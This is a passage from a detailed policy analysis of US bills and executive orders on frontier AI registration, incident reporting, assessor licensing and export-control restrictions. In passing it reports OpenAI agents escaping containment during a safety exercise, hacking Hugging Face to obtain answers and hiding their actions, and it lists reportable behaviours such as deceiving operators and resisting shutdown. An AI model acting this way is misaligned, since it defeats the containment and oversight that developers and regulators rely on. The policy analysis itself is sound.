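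All frontier developers would also have to report critical safety incidents, such as the theft of model weights or the loss of control of a model, within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one had occurred. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours. Officials could use the contacts in the register to follow up quickly with a large developer.

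Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and another cosponsor, gave a recent example of what she wanted companies to report. She said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment the week the sponsors introduced the bill. The bill doesn't define loss of control, but a breakout like that would plausibly count.

Large developers would have to write and publish a frontier AI framework, then hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed it. The auditor and the developer couldn't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee couldn't depend on the result. Because the audit would mainly test whether a company had followed its own framework, a company with a weak framework could pass, although the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements for what frameworks contain.

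### Licences for the assessors

The largest developers would also need a second outside review, by an independent verification organisation (IVO). This is a private assessor, hired by the developer, that judges whether the company's framework and precautions are good enough. The standard is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months.

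To get a licence, these assessors would have to submit a plan describing their tests and methods. The Under Secretary could license an assessor only after finding that it was independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan was adequate, and would have to revoke the licence if, for instance, new technology made its methods obsolete. H.R. 9925 would thus license the firms that assess developers, rather than the developers themselves as Blumenthal and Hawley had proposed.

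This arrangement could ease the shortage of government experts that worried Blumenthal in 2023, since private assessors can pay higher salaries than a federal office. The Under Secretary would still need expertise to tell a good testing plan from a poor one.

An assessor couldn't stop a company from releasing a model. After receiving a report, the company would have 14 days to describe how it had responded, or planned to respond, to the recommended corrections. The assessor would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The bill would penalise a company for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or reply to it, but contains no express penalty for rejecting its advice. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, which might give the advice more force. Without such a rule, a company could reply that it would change nothing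 and accept the assessor's negative opinion.

Developers would choose their own assessors and might prefer lenient ones. But the Under Secretary would have to revoke an assessor's licence if models it had verified turned out to be too dangerous, unless the assessor showed that it had found the fault and recommended an adequate fix that the developer then failed to make. Assessors would therefore have a strong reason to report every problem they found, and perhaps also some they doubted were real.

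The threat of losing the licence would matter a great deal, because the bill protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over catastrophes, except those over death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. But if there were only two or three assessors, officials might hesitate to revoke one's licence and leave its clients without an assessor. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many assessors there are and how independent they remain.

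The largest developers would not need an assessor until at least a year after the Under Secretary licensed one with capacity to take a client. If no applicant qualified, this requirement would never take effect. The register would still open, because its start date doesn't depend on assessors being licensed.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use because of an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk that the model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident such as a cyberattack. An assessor that found such a risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours.

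The Secretary could act against any frontier developer, even one that had not registered or filed anything else. That would close the gap in S. 5616 for companies that never filed.

The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, normally after giving the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem. If the developer received the order on 1 March, it would have until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold the hearing and decide. The order would lapse by 15 April at the latest, so a decision on the last possible day, 10 April, would leave five days to issue a final order. Final orders would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew them by making a new finding each time.

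Breaking an order could cost up to $10 million a day, a thousand times the fine for failing to register. A wilful offender could also go to prison for up to ten years. A company under an order would stay on the register. The bill would also stop any other federal official, including the president, from restricting a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk except through this procedure.

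### A clause from New York

Section 4(k) closely follows New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York State" without a current disclosure statement. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

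The federal clause uses the same three verbs and keeps "in whole or in part", although the phrase makes little sense once the state's name has gone. The ownership percentages and the three contacts match too. The New York text came first, so the federal drafters almost certainly borrowed from it. They did make several changes:

| Subject | RAISE Act | H.R. 9925 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine renewal | Every two years | Every year |
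| Contents of the statement | A set list, plus anything else the state office requires | A set list |
| What registrants pay for | Running the whole law | Running the register |
| Action against an unregistered company | By the state office, after notice and a hearing | By the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general, in court |
| Reporting a loss of control | Only if it causes death or bodily injury | Whether or not anyone is hurt |

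The difference in funding could become serious. New York would charge registrants for both the staff who keep the list and the staff who read incident reports. Under the federal bill, Congress would have to fund report reading and the licensing of assessors separately.

New York may also cover a new developer earlier than H.R. 9925 would, because its definition of a frontier developer includes a company that has started a training run and intends to use more than the threshold amount of computing. H.R. 9925 omits the words about intention, so a company might argue that it isn't covered until the run has passed 10^26 operations.

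The federal bill would override state rules of this kind, and the sponsors' summary lists the RAISE Act among them. That provision has no delayed start, so New York might have to stop enforcing its register a year before the federal one opened.

### From the June draft to the July bill

H.R. 9925 came from the first title of the June discussion draft, "Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance" (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026). The draft already defined many of the bill's main terms, including large frontier developers, frontier AI frameworks and independent verification organisations (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*).

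The same title would have established CAISI, the federal testing office, in statute, with a director appointed by the Secretary of Commerce, and required it to write voluntary guidelines for AI security. H.R. 9925 makes the new Under Secretary responsible for the register, the binding rules on frameworks and the licensing of assessors, and doesn't mention CAISI.

*Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), an analysis by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the House Democratic Commission on AI came out against the draft within hours, even though Trahan and two other Democrats supported it. The July bill left out the draft's whistleblower protections.

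### Criticism of the July bill

*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a post on LessWrong, objected that the bill relies heavily on the Under Secretary but creates the position in a single line of its definitions. S. 5616 had provided for Senate confirmation, up to 50 special hires and $50 million. H.R. 9925 lets the Secretary of Commerce choose the Under Secretary and authorises no money beyond the registration fees. A few people could keep a register of a few companies, but they would find it much harder to write the rules for licensing assessors within the 180 days allowed. The Secretary could lend the office staff from elsewhere in the department, but the bill doesn't require that.

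Americans for Responsible Innovation considered the bill an improvement on the June draft, but criticised it in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* for giving whistleblowers no way to report violations. *Congress moves at tech pace* disagreed in part, pointing out that any member of the public, including an employee, could report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence, but objected that the employee could then lose their job. The bill partly supports both criticisms. An employee could use the confidential channel to report stolen model weights, but the channel isn't designed for reporting that the company has lied in its disclosure statement or misled its auditor.

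Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, called the bill the best proposal so far. Its analyst Nicholas Garcia wrote that the frontier "needs real rules, not voluntary guardrails" (quoted in *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, Office of Rep. Lori Trahan). The bill makes registration, publication and audits compulsory, but its rules on how safe a model must be are much looser, because each company sets its own risk thresholds and its assessor weighs benefits against risks.

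Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who helped introduce the bill, called it "not perfect" at the time. Kelley reported that a month later, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models online, Subramanyam wanted to add requirements for containing models. Officials would learn of an escape from an incident report within three days, but a containment rule could require precautions beforehand.

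### Trahan's November revision

On 19 November 2026, Trahan released a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act and said the full text would follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. By 4 December, Obernolte had not formally joined the new version, though Trahan said they were still talking, Hashim and colleagues reported. They wrote that under the revision, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up an evaluation regime for advanced AI, and independent verification organisations would do the testing. The government could block dangerous models, which H.R. 9925 already allows through emergency orders.

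Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill no longer displaces stronger state laws. They don't discuss the federal register, but if the bill keeps it, a large developer working in New York could have to file nearly the same statement with both the state and the Commerce Department. Congress could avoid the duplication by letting one filing satisfy both governments. New York already allows something similar for incident reports. Its office can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule if the developer sends the state a copy.

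Hashim and colleagues also judged the revision the least prescriptive of three competing bills because it sets no binding federal safety standards. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government standards. Trahan's version would still place the licensing requirement on the assessors. H.R. 9925 itself hasn't changed, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) page lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

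## Bills that used certification, public reports or bans instead of a register

The register in H.R. 9925 would list a developer's owners and contacts but almost nothing about its models. Other members of Congress sought more information about models, or more control over them, without a register. They proposed that companies certify their own systems, publish reports or tell the government about dangerous abilities. In late 2026, one group of sponsors proposed federal safety standards and another proposed a ban.

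### Companies that vouch for themselves

Senators John Thune (R-SD) and Amy Klobuchar (D-MN) introduced S. 3312 in November 2023, two months after the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. They chose self-certification over licensing because they thought it would create fewer bottlenecks in the federal government, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk.

U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023) covers AI systems based on how people use them, not on how much computing went into them. In the version that the Senate Commerce Committee approved, a "critical-impact" system is one that makes or shapes decisions about criminal justice, running critical infrastructure, or collecting people's biometric data without consent. It must also pose a significant risk to safety or violate constitutional rights. A company could have trained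 a model of any size without filing anything, as long as nobody used it for a purpose the bill covered.

Most of the duties fall on the deployer, the organisation that operates the system, which may not be the company that built it. A firm planning to run part of a power grid with AI would have had to:

1. assess the risks at least 30 days before putting the system into use
2. send the Secretary of Commerce a report within 90 days of finishing the assessment
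3. certify that the system met any federal testing standards that applied to it
4. repeat the assessment at least every two years
5. fix any breach of a standard, and report on it within ten days of notifying the Secretary

Oddly, the bill would have let a firm start using a system before reporting on it. A firm that finished its assessment on 1 June could have switched the system on by 1 July and sent its report on 30 August, so officials might have learned of the system two months after it began running the grid. The bill would also have expressly barred officials from stopping a public release because of what they read in the report.

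Certification would have started slowly. The Secretary would have had a year to write a plan and could not have issued standards before submitting it. A new standard would normally have taken effect at least 180 days after that. If the bill had become law on 18 December 2024 and the Secretary had used the whole year, no firm would have had to certify anything before mid-June 2026.

Each new standard the Secretary issued would also have reduced what firms had to report, because they could have left out information on the subject it covered, such as how they monitor risk. Officials would then have received a firm's assurance that it met the standard instead of a description of what it did. Firms could also have withheld trade secrets and confidential business information, which might cover much of what an inspector would want to see.

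The bill would have barred a firm from certifying a system if reasonable care would have revealed that the certificate was misleading. Fines could reach $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product, whichever was greater, and the Secretary could ban a firm that intentionally broke the law from deploying such systems. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop a breach of the certification rules. The committee added a power to investigate. Without it, the Secretary would have depended heavily on firms' honesty.

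A developer that supplied the underlying model would have had to give the deployer an overview of the model's training data, structure and known risks. It would not have had to send this overview directly to the government, and the fines would have applied only to deployers. A developer that operated its own system would have had both sets of duties.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called S. 3312 the most comprehensive framework for high-risk AI yet introduced in Congress, though its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* also lists several shortcomings. The bill could have shown officials where AI was making important decisions, which a list of developers can't do, but it was a poor way to find out who was building frontier models.

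### Public reports on each model

In December 2023, Representatives Don Beyer of Virginia and Anna Eshoo of California, both Democrats, introduced the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act, H.R. 6881. It would have directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection agency, to decide what companies must disclose about foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data. The *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023* (U.S. Congress, 2023) opens with findings about copyright lawsuits, and one of its aims was to help copyright owners find out whether a company had trained on their work.

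The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023 would have covered only models that met two conditions. A model needed more than 30,000 monthly users or 100,000 monthly outputs, thresholds a small start-up could reach. It also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The bill never got past referral (LegiList, *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2023*, 2023).

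Beyer tried again on 26 March 2026 with H.R. 8094, joined by Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, and Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. The new version, U.S. Congress' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), covers a company that offers a foundation model meeting any one of four tests:

- it can do, or someone could easily modify it to do, tasks that pose a significant risk to security, consumers, civil rights or public health
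- it has more than 10 million monthly users
- people download it more than 10 million times a month
- its training took more than 10^26 operations

The FTC would have a year to write the rules, which would apply 90 days later. A company would then send the agency information on each model and publish some of it on its website. It would have to summarise where the training data came from, describe the model's purpose and limitations, disclose the computing power used and give test results on subjects such as biological weapons, elections and medical advice. The FTC would publish similar information on one public web page, in a machine-readable format.

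The FTC page would come close to being a public register of models, whereas H.R. 9925 would leave public reports scattered across developers' websites. Researchers could use the FTC page to see which large models were available and compare how they handled questions about pathogens. The value of that comparison would depend on the quality of the tests, which companies could run themselves.

The FTC page would omit models that companies kept for their own staff, because the bill covers only companies that provide use of a model or services from it. The bill also exempts "fully open-source" models but doesn't define the term. The sponsors included a test based on downloads, so they presumably expected to cover some models with public weights, perhaps those whose developers keep the training data or code private.

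H.R. 8094 would let companies redact information to protect security or public safety, or to comply with federal law, but they would have to briefly justify each redaction. Protecting trade secrets is not a permitted reason, which makes the bill stricter than S. 3312 on this point. However, the FTC would have to warn a company that the law covered it at least 14 days before taking any action, so a developer that never filed could wait for the agency to find it.

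According to *Jacobs, Beyer, Lawler Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Promote AI Foundation Model Transparency* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, the public generally can't find out how developers train and test foundation models. Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* reported that companies preferred one federal transparency requirement to several state ones. H.R. 8094 has no clause overriding state law, so it would add a federal report to the state ones.

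### Reports of dangerous abilities

On 25 June 2026, Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477). His office said in *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act* that the United States had "no clear and formal mechanism to learn when something goes wrong". Blumenthal had made much the same complaint at the July 2023 hearing.

The government would draw up the list of companies itself. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set thresholds, based on capability or something else, and designate the developers and models that could threaten national security or public safety. A designated developer would have seven days to report any of the following after learning of it:

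- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or gain access it shouldn't have
- theft of model weights, or a credible attempt at it
- an ability to speed up serious cyberattacks
- an ability, unprompted, to automate or greatly accelerate AI research, with serious implications for security
- an ability to help people make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
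- a near miss that ended safely only through luck

The Secretary could add to the list by regulation. If a report showed an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders and several committee chairs within 48 hours.

Most incident reports under Moran's FRONTIER Act would follow something going wrong, but the bill would also require a report when a developer discovers that a model could help someone build a weapon, even if nobody has tried. Officials would find that much more useful than an address and three contacts. Because the Secretary would give particular weight to these abilities when choosing which models to cover, many covered models would probably require a report from the start.

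But the bill wouldn't require developers to test their models for risks. A developer would have to report only what it knows or reasonably believes, so a company that never tested its model for help with pathogens would have less to disclose than a competitor that did. S. 2938 avoids this problem by requiring federal tests.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked Hugging Face to find answers for their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. Moran's bill excuses behaviour that a developer draws out solely through a test designed for that purpose, if the model isn't in public use and wouldn't act that way once it was. OpenAI could have tried to rely on this exception, but it would have had to argue that the exercise was designed to produce such behaviour,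 which is hard to believe when the agents attacked an outside company.

To encourage candour, the bill would keep the reports from the public and bar their use as evidence against the developer. Governments couldn't use them to regulate the company or to punish it for anything except breaking the reporting law. They could still act on a report to prevent harm, and could bring a case based on evidence they found elsewhere. Developers that failed to report could face penalties of up to $2 million a day. The bill wouldn't give the Secretary a new power to halt a dangerous model, so officials would need authority under another law to do so.

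PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) reported that the Secretary would consult developers on the thresholds to avoid unnecessary burdens. H.R. 9333 would instead make reporting voluntary. NIST would collect reports of AI flaws and failures, and the bill supports a national database of them, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*.

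### Federal standards in the SAFE AI Act

Beyer and Jacobs moved well beyond public reports with the SAFE AI Act, which they outlined with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, on 19 November 2026. Jacobs's office called it "sweeping". According to Hashim and colleagues, it would require advanced models to meet government standards, and the government would test them.

This would give officials results from their own tests, whereas H.R. 8094 would let a company choose a benchmark on which its model scores well. The standard could work much like a licence if a model had to meet it before release, as Amodei proposed in 2023. If officials tested models only after release, it would work more like a product-safety rule, and a dangerous model might already be in use, or copies of its weights might be circulating, by the time it failed. Either way, the government would need to know which models exist,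 so a short registration requirement would be as useful here as in S. 2938.

### A ban, and a pause until there are rules

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026. Sanders referred to the Hugging Face attack in his announcement. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development and direct the United States to seek international agreements against superintelligence, according to Sanders' office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

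*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or one that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Systems that someone could easily modify to reach human performance also count. The first definition doesn't specify which people or how many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that it covers models already on sale.

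The pause would last until a new federal regulator, which MeriTalk described as a cabinet-level agency, was running and had established clear rules and "model review processes". Any filing or licensing duty would come from the agency's rules. If developers had to pass its review before resuming work, the review would amount to a licence. Until then, even a company with a perfect safety record would have to stop, whereas under the 2023 framework it could have applied for permission.

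Stoll, in *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Superintelligence Ban With 'Corporate Death Penalty'*, quoted proposed penalties of up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The sponsors compared these with existing penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. The agency would also "supervise the destruction" of any superintelligence.

A ban does not by itself give the government any information. To enforce this ban, the agency would have to find out who was training advanced models and what those models could do, and a company breaking the law would have a strong incentive to hide both. A register, or the Romney framework's reports on chip purchases, would give inspectors initial leads.

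### Which bills reached a committee vote

S. 3312 advanced furthest of the bills described here. The Senate Commerce Committee approved an amended version on 31 July 2024, according to LegiScan's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), but did not send it to the full Senate until December. The House Science Committee approved H.R. 9720, another bill on incidents, by voice vote on 25 September 2024, five days after its introduction, according to Open States' *AI Incident Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2024).

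H.R. 8094 and Moran's bill both went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026) and LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) list no later action on either, and Moran's bill had no cosponsors. The SAFE AI Act was still a draft in early December, and no committee had voted on the ban.

The bills that proposed pre-release review (S. 5616), compulsory tests (S. 2938) and a register (H.R. 9925) never reached a committee vote. This is only weak evidence that bills with lighter duties advance further. Beyer's proposal for public reports stalled in two Congresses, while Thune's S. 3312 won committee approval with heavier duties, including federal standards and a possible ban on offenders. Thune and several of his cosponsors sat on that committee, which probably helped the bill at least as much as its use of certification instead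 of licensing.

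## Executive orders that required or invited reports from developers

While these bills were in committee, two presidents used executive orders to get information from AI developers. An executive order is a president's written instruction to federal agencies. It can use only powers that the Constitution or an existing law gives the president, and a later president can revoke it without Congress's approval. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 required developers to submit some reports. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025, and in June 2026 he signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their models before release.

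### The 2023 order and the Defense Production Act

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023, seven weeks after Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework. Section 4.2 told the Secretary of Commerce to require continuing reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or intended to. These were large general-purpose models that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A Commerce Department notice in the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, sets out what the companies had to report:

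- their current and planned training, and how they protected it from interference
- who owned and held the model weights, and how they guarded them
- the results of red-teaming, and what they had done about any problems

Anyone who acquired, built or possessed a large computing cluster (linked machines that could train such a model) also had to report its location and total computing power.

Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a national security law then 73 years old (Bloomberg Law, *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight*, 2023). The Act lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony where "necessary or appropriate" to administer it. This power expressly covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The Commerce Department already used it to survey important industries about their staff, finances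 and supply chains.

The Commerce Department argued that the armed forces would need dual-use models. It said makers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals-intelligence equipment already used AI, so officials needed to know how many American companies could build these models, how reliable the models were and how well companies protected them from attack. It also said the country had to prepare for adversaries who might use the models to develop weapons.

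That last argument depends on the broadest reading of the Act. A survey of jet-engine makers measures what an industry can supply, but asking whether a chatbot could help a terrorist make a pathogen is closer to safety regulation, especially if the developer sells nothing to the military. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, noted that the order responded to concerns including algorithmic discrimination and job losses, while section 4.2 relied on a Cold War-era defence law for its authority.

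The government had its strongest case for collecting information, because Congress had written that power broadly. Using the same power to forbid a release would have been much harder to defend. A White House spokesperson said the mandate was enforceable, according to an MIT Technology Review report quoted in Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*. No court appears to have ruled on the question before Trump revoked the order. A bill such as S. 5616 would have avoided the dispute by giving Commerce its powers directly.

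Section 4.2 also called for records and reports on foreigners who used American cloud computing, including to train large models. Biden based this part on a national emergency declared over cyberattacks, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 118-75*. He therefore needed two legal bases for duties that the Romney framework would have put in one law.

### A quarterly notice and a questionnaire

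Commerce began collecting reports before it had a permanent rule. On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a compulsory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. In September 2024 the bureau proposed a rule that would have required regular reports, and gave the public until 11 October to comment.

The rule would have covered American citizens and permanent residents, organisations formed under American law, and any individual located in the United States. They would have had to email the bureau every quarter if they were doing either of these things, or planned to within six months:

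- conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations
- acquiring or building a cluster with fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of more than 10^20 operations a second

A cluster running at 10^20 operations a second would reach 10^26 in under 12 days. The second test would therefore have shown officials where someone could train a very large model, even if nobody had announced a plan to train one. The order set a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. The bureau planned to cover those models in a separate survey.

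Notices would have been due by email on the fifteenth of January, April, July and October, and would only have had to identify the activity. The bureau would then have sent questions on the subjects listed in the order and on anything else relevant to a model's safety and reliability or to national security. The company would have had 30 days to answer.

A company that planned in March to start a training run on 1 August would have had to tell the bureau by 15 April. If the bureau sent its questions on 22 April, the answers would have been due on 22 May. If officials told the company on 2 June that its answers were incomplete, it would have had until 16 June to correct them. The company would have had seven days to answer any further questions clarifying its answers, though it could ask for longer. Officials could have had a full set of answers six weeks before training began.

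The timetable worked less well when a company started training soon after deciding to. A company that decided on 20 April to start training on 1 June wouldn't have had to report the run until 15 July, six weeks after it began. The Romney framework would have avoided this problem by requiring notice before each run.

If a company that had already filed a report had nothing new to add, it would have had to confirm this in each of the next seven quarters before it could stop filing. This would have helped officials distinguish a company that had stopped training large models from one that had forgotten to file.

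The proposal required developers to notify the bureau and then complete a questionnaire. It gave the bureau no power to delay a training run or block a release, whatever the answers revealed. The proposed section set no penalty of its own, so enforcement would have depended on existing penalties under the Defense Production Act.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, all of them well-resourced, and that the survey would take new respondents a total of 5,000 hours a year. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 83 hours each per quarter, or roughly two weeks' work for one person, which is a small burden for a company that can afford such a training run. The estimate could be as low as zero because, according to the bureau, the threshold was higher than the computing used for "all or virtually all models in use". *Comments to the Bureau of Industry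 and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024), a response from the Center for Data Innovation, objected to the use of computing thresholds.

The public would not have seen the companies' answers, because the Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would harm the national defence. This rule protects trade secrets and security details, but it would also have prevented outside researchers from checking whether the answers were true.

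### The end of compulsory reports

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, in an order that also rescinded many of Biden's other orders, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Commerce had been collecting reports for just under a year.

The Commerce Department had not turned its proposal into a binding rule, so no company ever owed a quarterly notice. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as unfinished in mid-November 2024, two months before the change of president. Commerce may never have formally withdrawn the proposal, but the order it was meant to carry out no longer existed.

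The revocation also mattered for S. 5616, which the Romney group had introduced a month earlier. The bill left out their framework's requirement that developers give notice before training. The proposed rule would have given Commerce much the same information, though the sponsors didn't give this as their reason for dropping the requirement.

Some cooperation continued by agreement. NIST, the federal standards institute, already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive major new models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced similar testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Later that month, the details disappeared from the government's website for reasons that were not immediately clear, according to ARY News' *Microsoft, Google,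 xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws did not restore mandatory reporting.

### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). He had postponed an earlier version in May, after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The final order cut the proposed government review period from 90 days to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

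The order gave agencies 60 days to design two things. One was a classified test of a model's hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency would use to decide whether it was a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for developers. A developer could use it to:

1. ask the government whether a model under development is covered
2. give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners"
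3. work with officials to choose those partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure

The 30 days are a maximum, and they come before a release to trusted partners, which may come some time before a public launch. A developer that planned to give banks early access on 1 October could give officials access on 1 September, on 29 September or not at all.

The 2026 order invites developers to provide access to a finished or nearly finished model. Biden's order had required them to report training plans, security details and test results. The 2026 order requests none of these, although the Congressional Research Service expects that participants may face probing questions about a model's design, training data and red-teaming. The invitation also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at designing pathogens would fall outside it.

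Participation under the June order is voluntary, whereas a statute could require every developer above a threshold to take part and fine those that didn't. The Congressional Research Service warned that the arrangement could miss important models if major developers declined, if officials defined "covered" too narrowly or if the review was too short. It also noted that the order didn't define "covered" and provided no new funding. H.R. 9925, by contrast, defines its terms publicly and would require companies to file.

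### An unpublished framework

The White House said in early August that it had finished the framework on time. It would not reveal the contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details.

Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition from the left and right had asked for the framework to be published, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. This puts those developers at a practical disadvantage, because a large company that knows the test can prepare for it months before release, while a smaller one may not know whether its model is covered. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026),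 in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers and whether participating companies may share models with foreign governments.

On 29 September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that Trump called "morally binding". According to Basu (2026), *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, it provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. The accord formalises self-regulation but mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called it only "a start". The same day, Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), but this order gave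 developers nothing new to report.

### Voluntary review backed by export controls

The June order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or "preclearance", meaning approval before release. Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Commerce acted after reports that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards. An unnamed White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us".

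Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It received approval for a general release in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that these events had made the framework "voluntary" in name only. Lee (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* before the framework was finished.

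The Center for American Progress, a liberal advocacy group, also called the Anthropic decision a stark contradiction of the June order. It is fair to say the decision contradicted the administration's stated policy. The legal contradiction is less clear, because the order's disclaimer applies only to its own section and doesn't stop Commerce from using export-control powers from elsewhere.

The licensing label fits in one important respect, because officials showed they could keep a model off the market. But the only evidence is one compelled shutdown and one launch that a company limited on request, which doesn't show that every developer needs approval. The arrangement also lacks the published criteria, deadline and appeal process that a licence applicant would normally get. The Center itself accepted that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model, and asked Congress to provide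 for disclosure and court review.

### How long reporting under an order lasts

Biden's order produced compulsory reports within three months, which no bill has done. But it depended on the president's support, and Biden's successor revoked it on his first day in office. A final rule would probably have lasted a little longer, because an agency usually has to propose a repeal and take comments before removing a rule. Commerce took more than ten months to publish a proposed rule, which left too little time to finish it before the election changed who would run the department.

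Executive policy can also become stricter without warning. Over ten days in June 2026, Anthropic went from being invited to share its models to being subject to an order restricting them, with no change in the law. A developer deciding whether to build a permanent reporting team would have had little reason to expect either policy to last.

A president can't revoke a statute, so a new administration that disliked H.R. 9925's register would have to persuade Congress to repeal it. The administration could still weaken the register by understaffing the office or declining to seek fines. But companies would still be legally required to file, and the law would let participating state attorneys general sue an unregistered company even if the federal government chose not to.

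## Which models and companies would have been covered

Blumenthal and Hawley gave GPT-4 as their example of a model whose developer should register, but GPT-4 would have been too small for S. 5616, S. 2938 or the FRONTIER Act. The nonprofit research institute Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train it. The threshold in the three later texts is 10^26, nearly five times as many.

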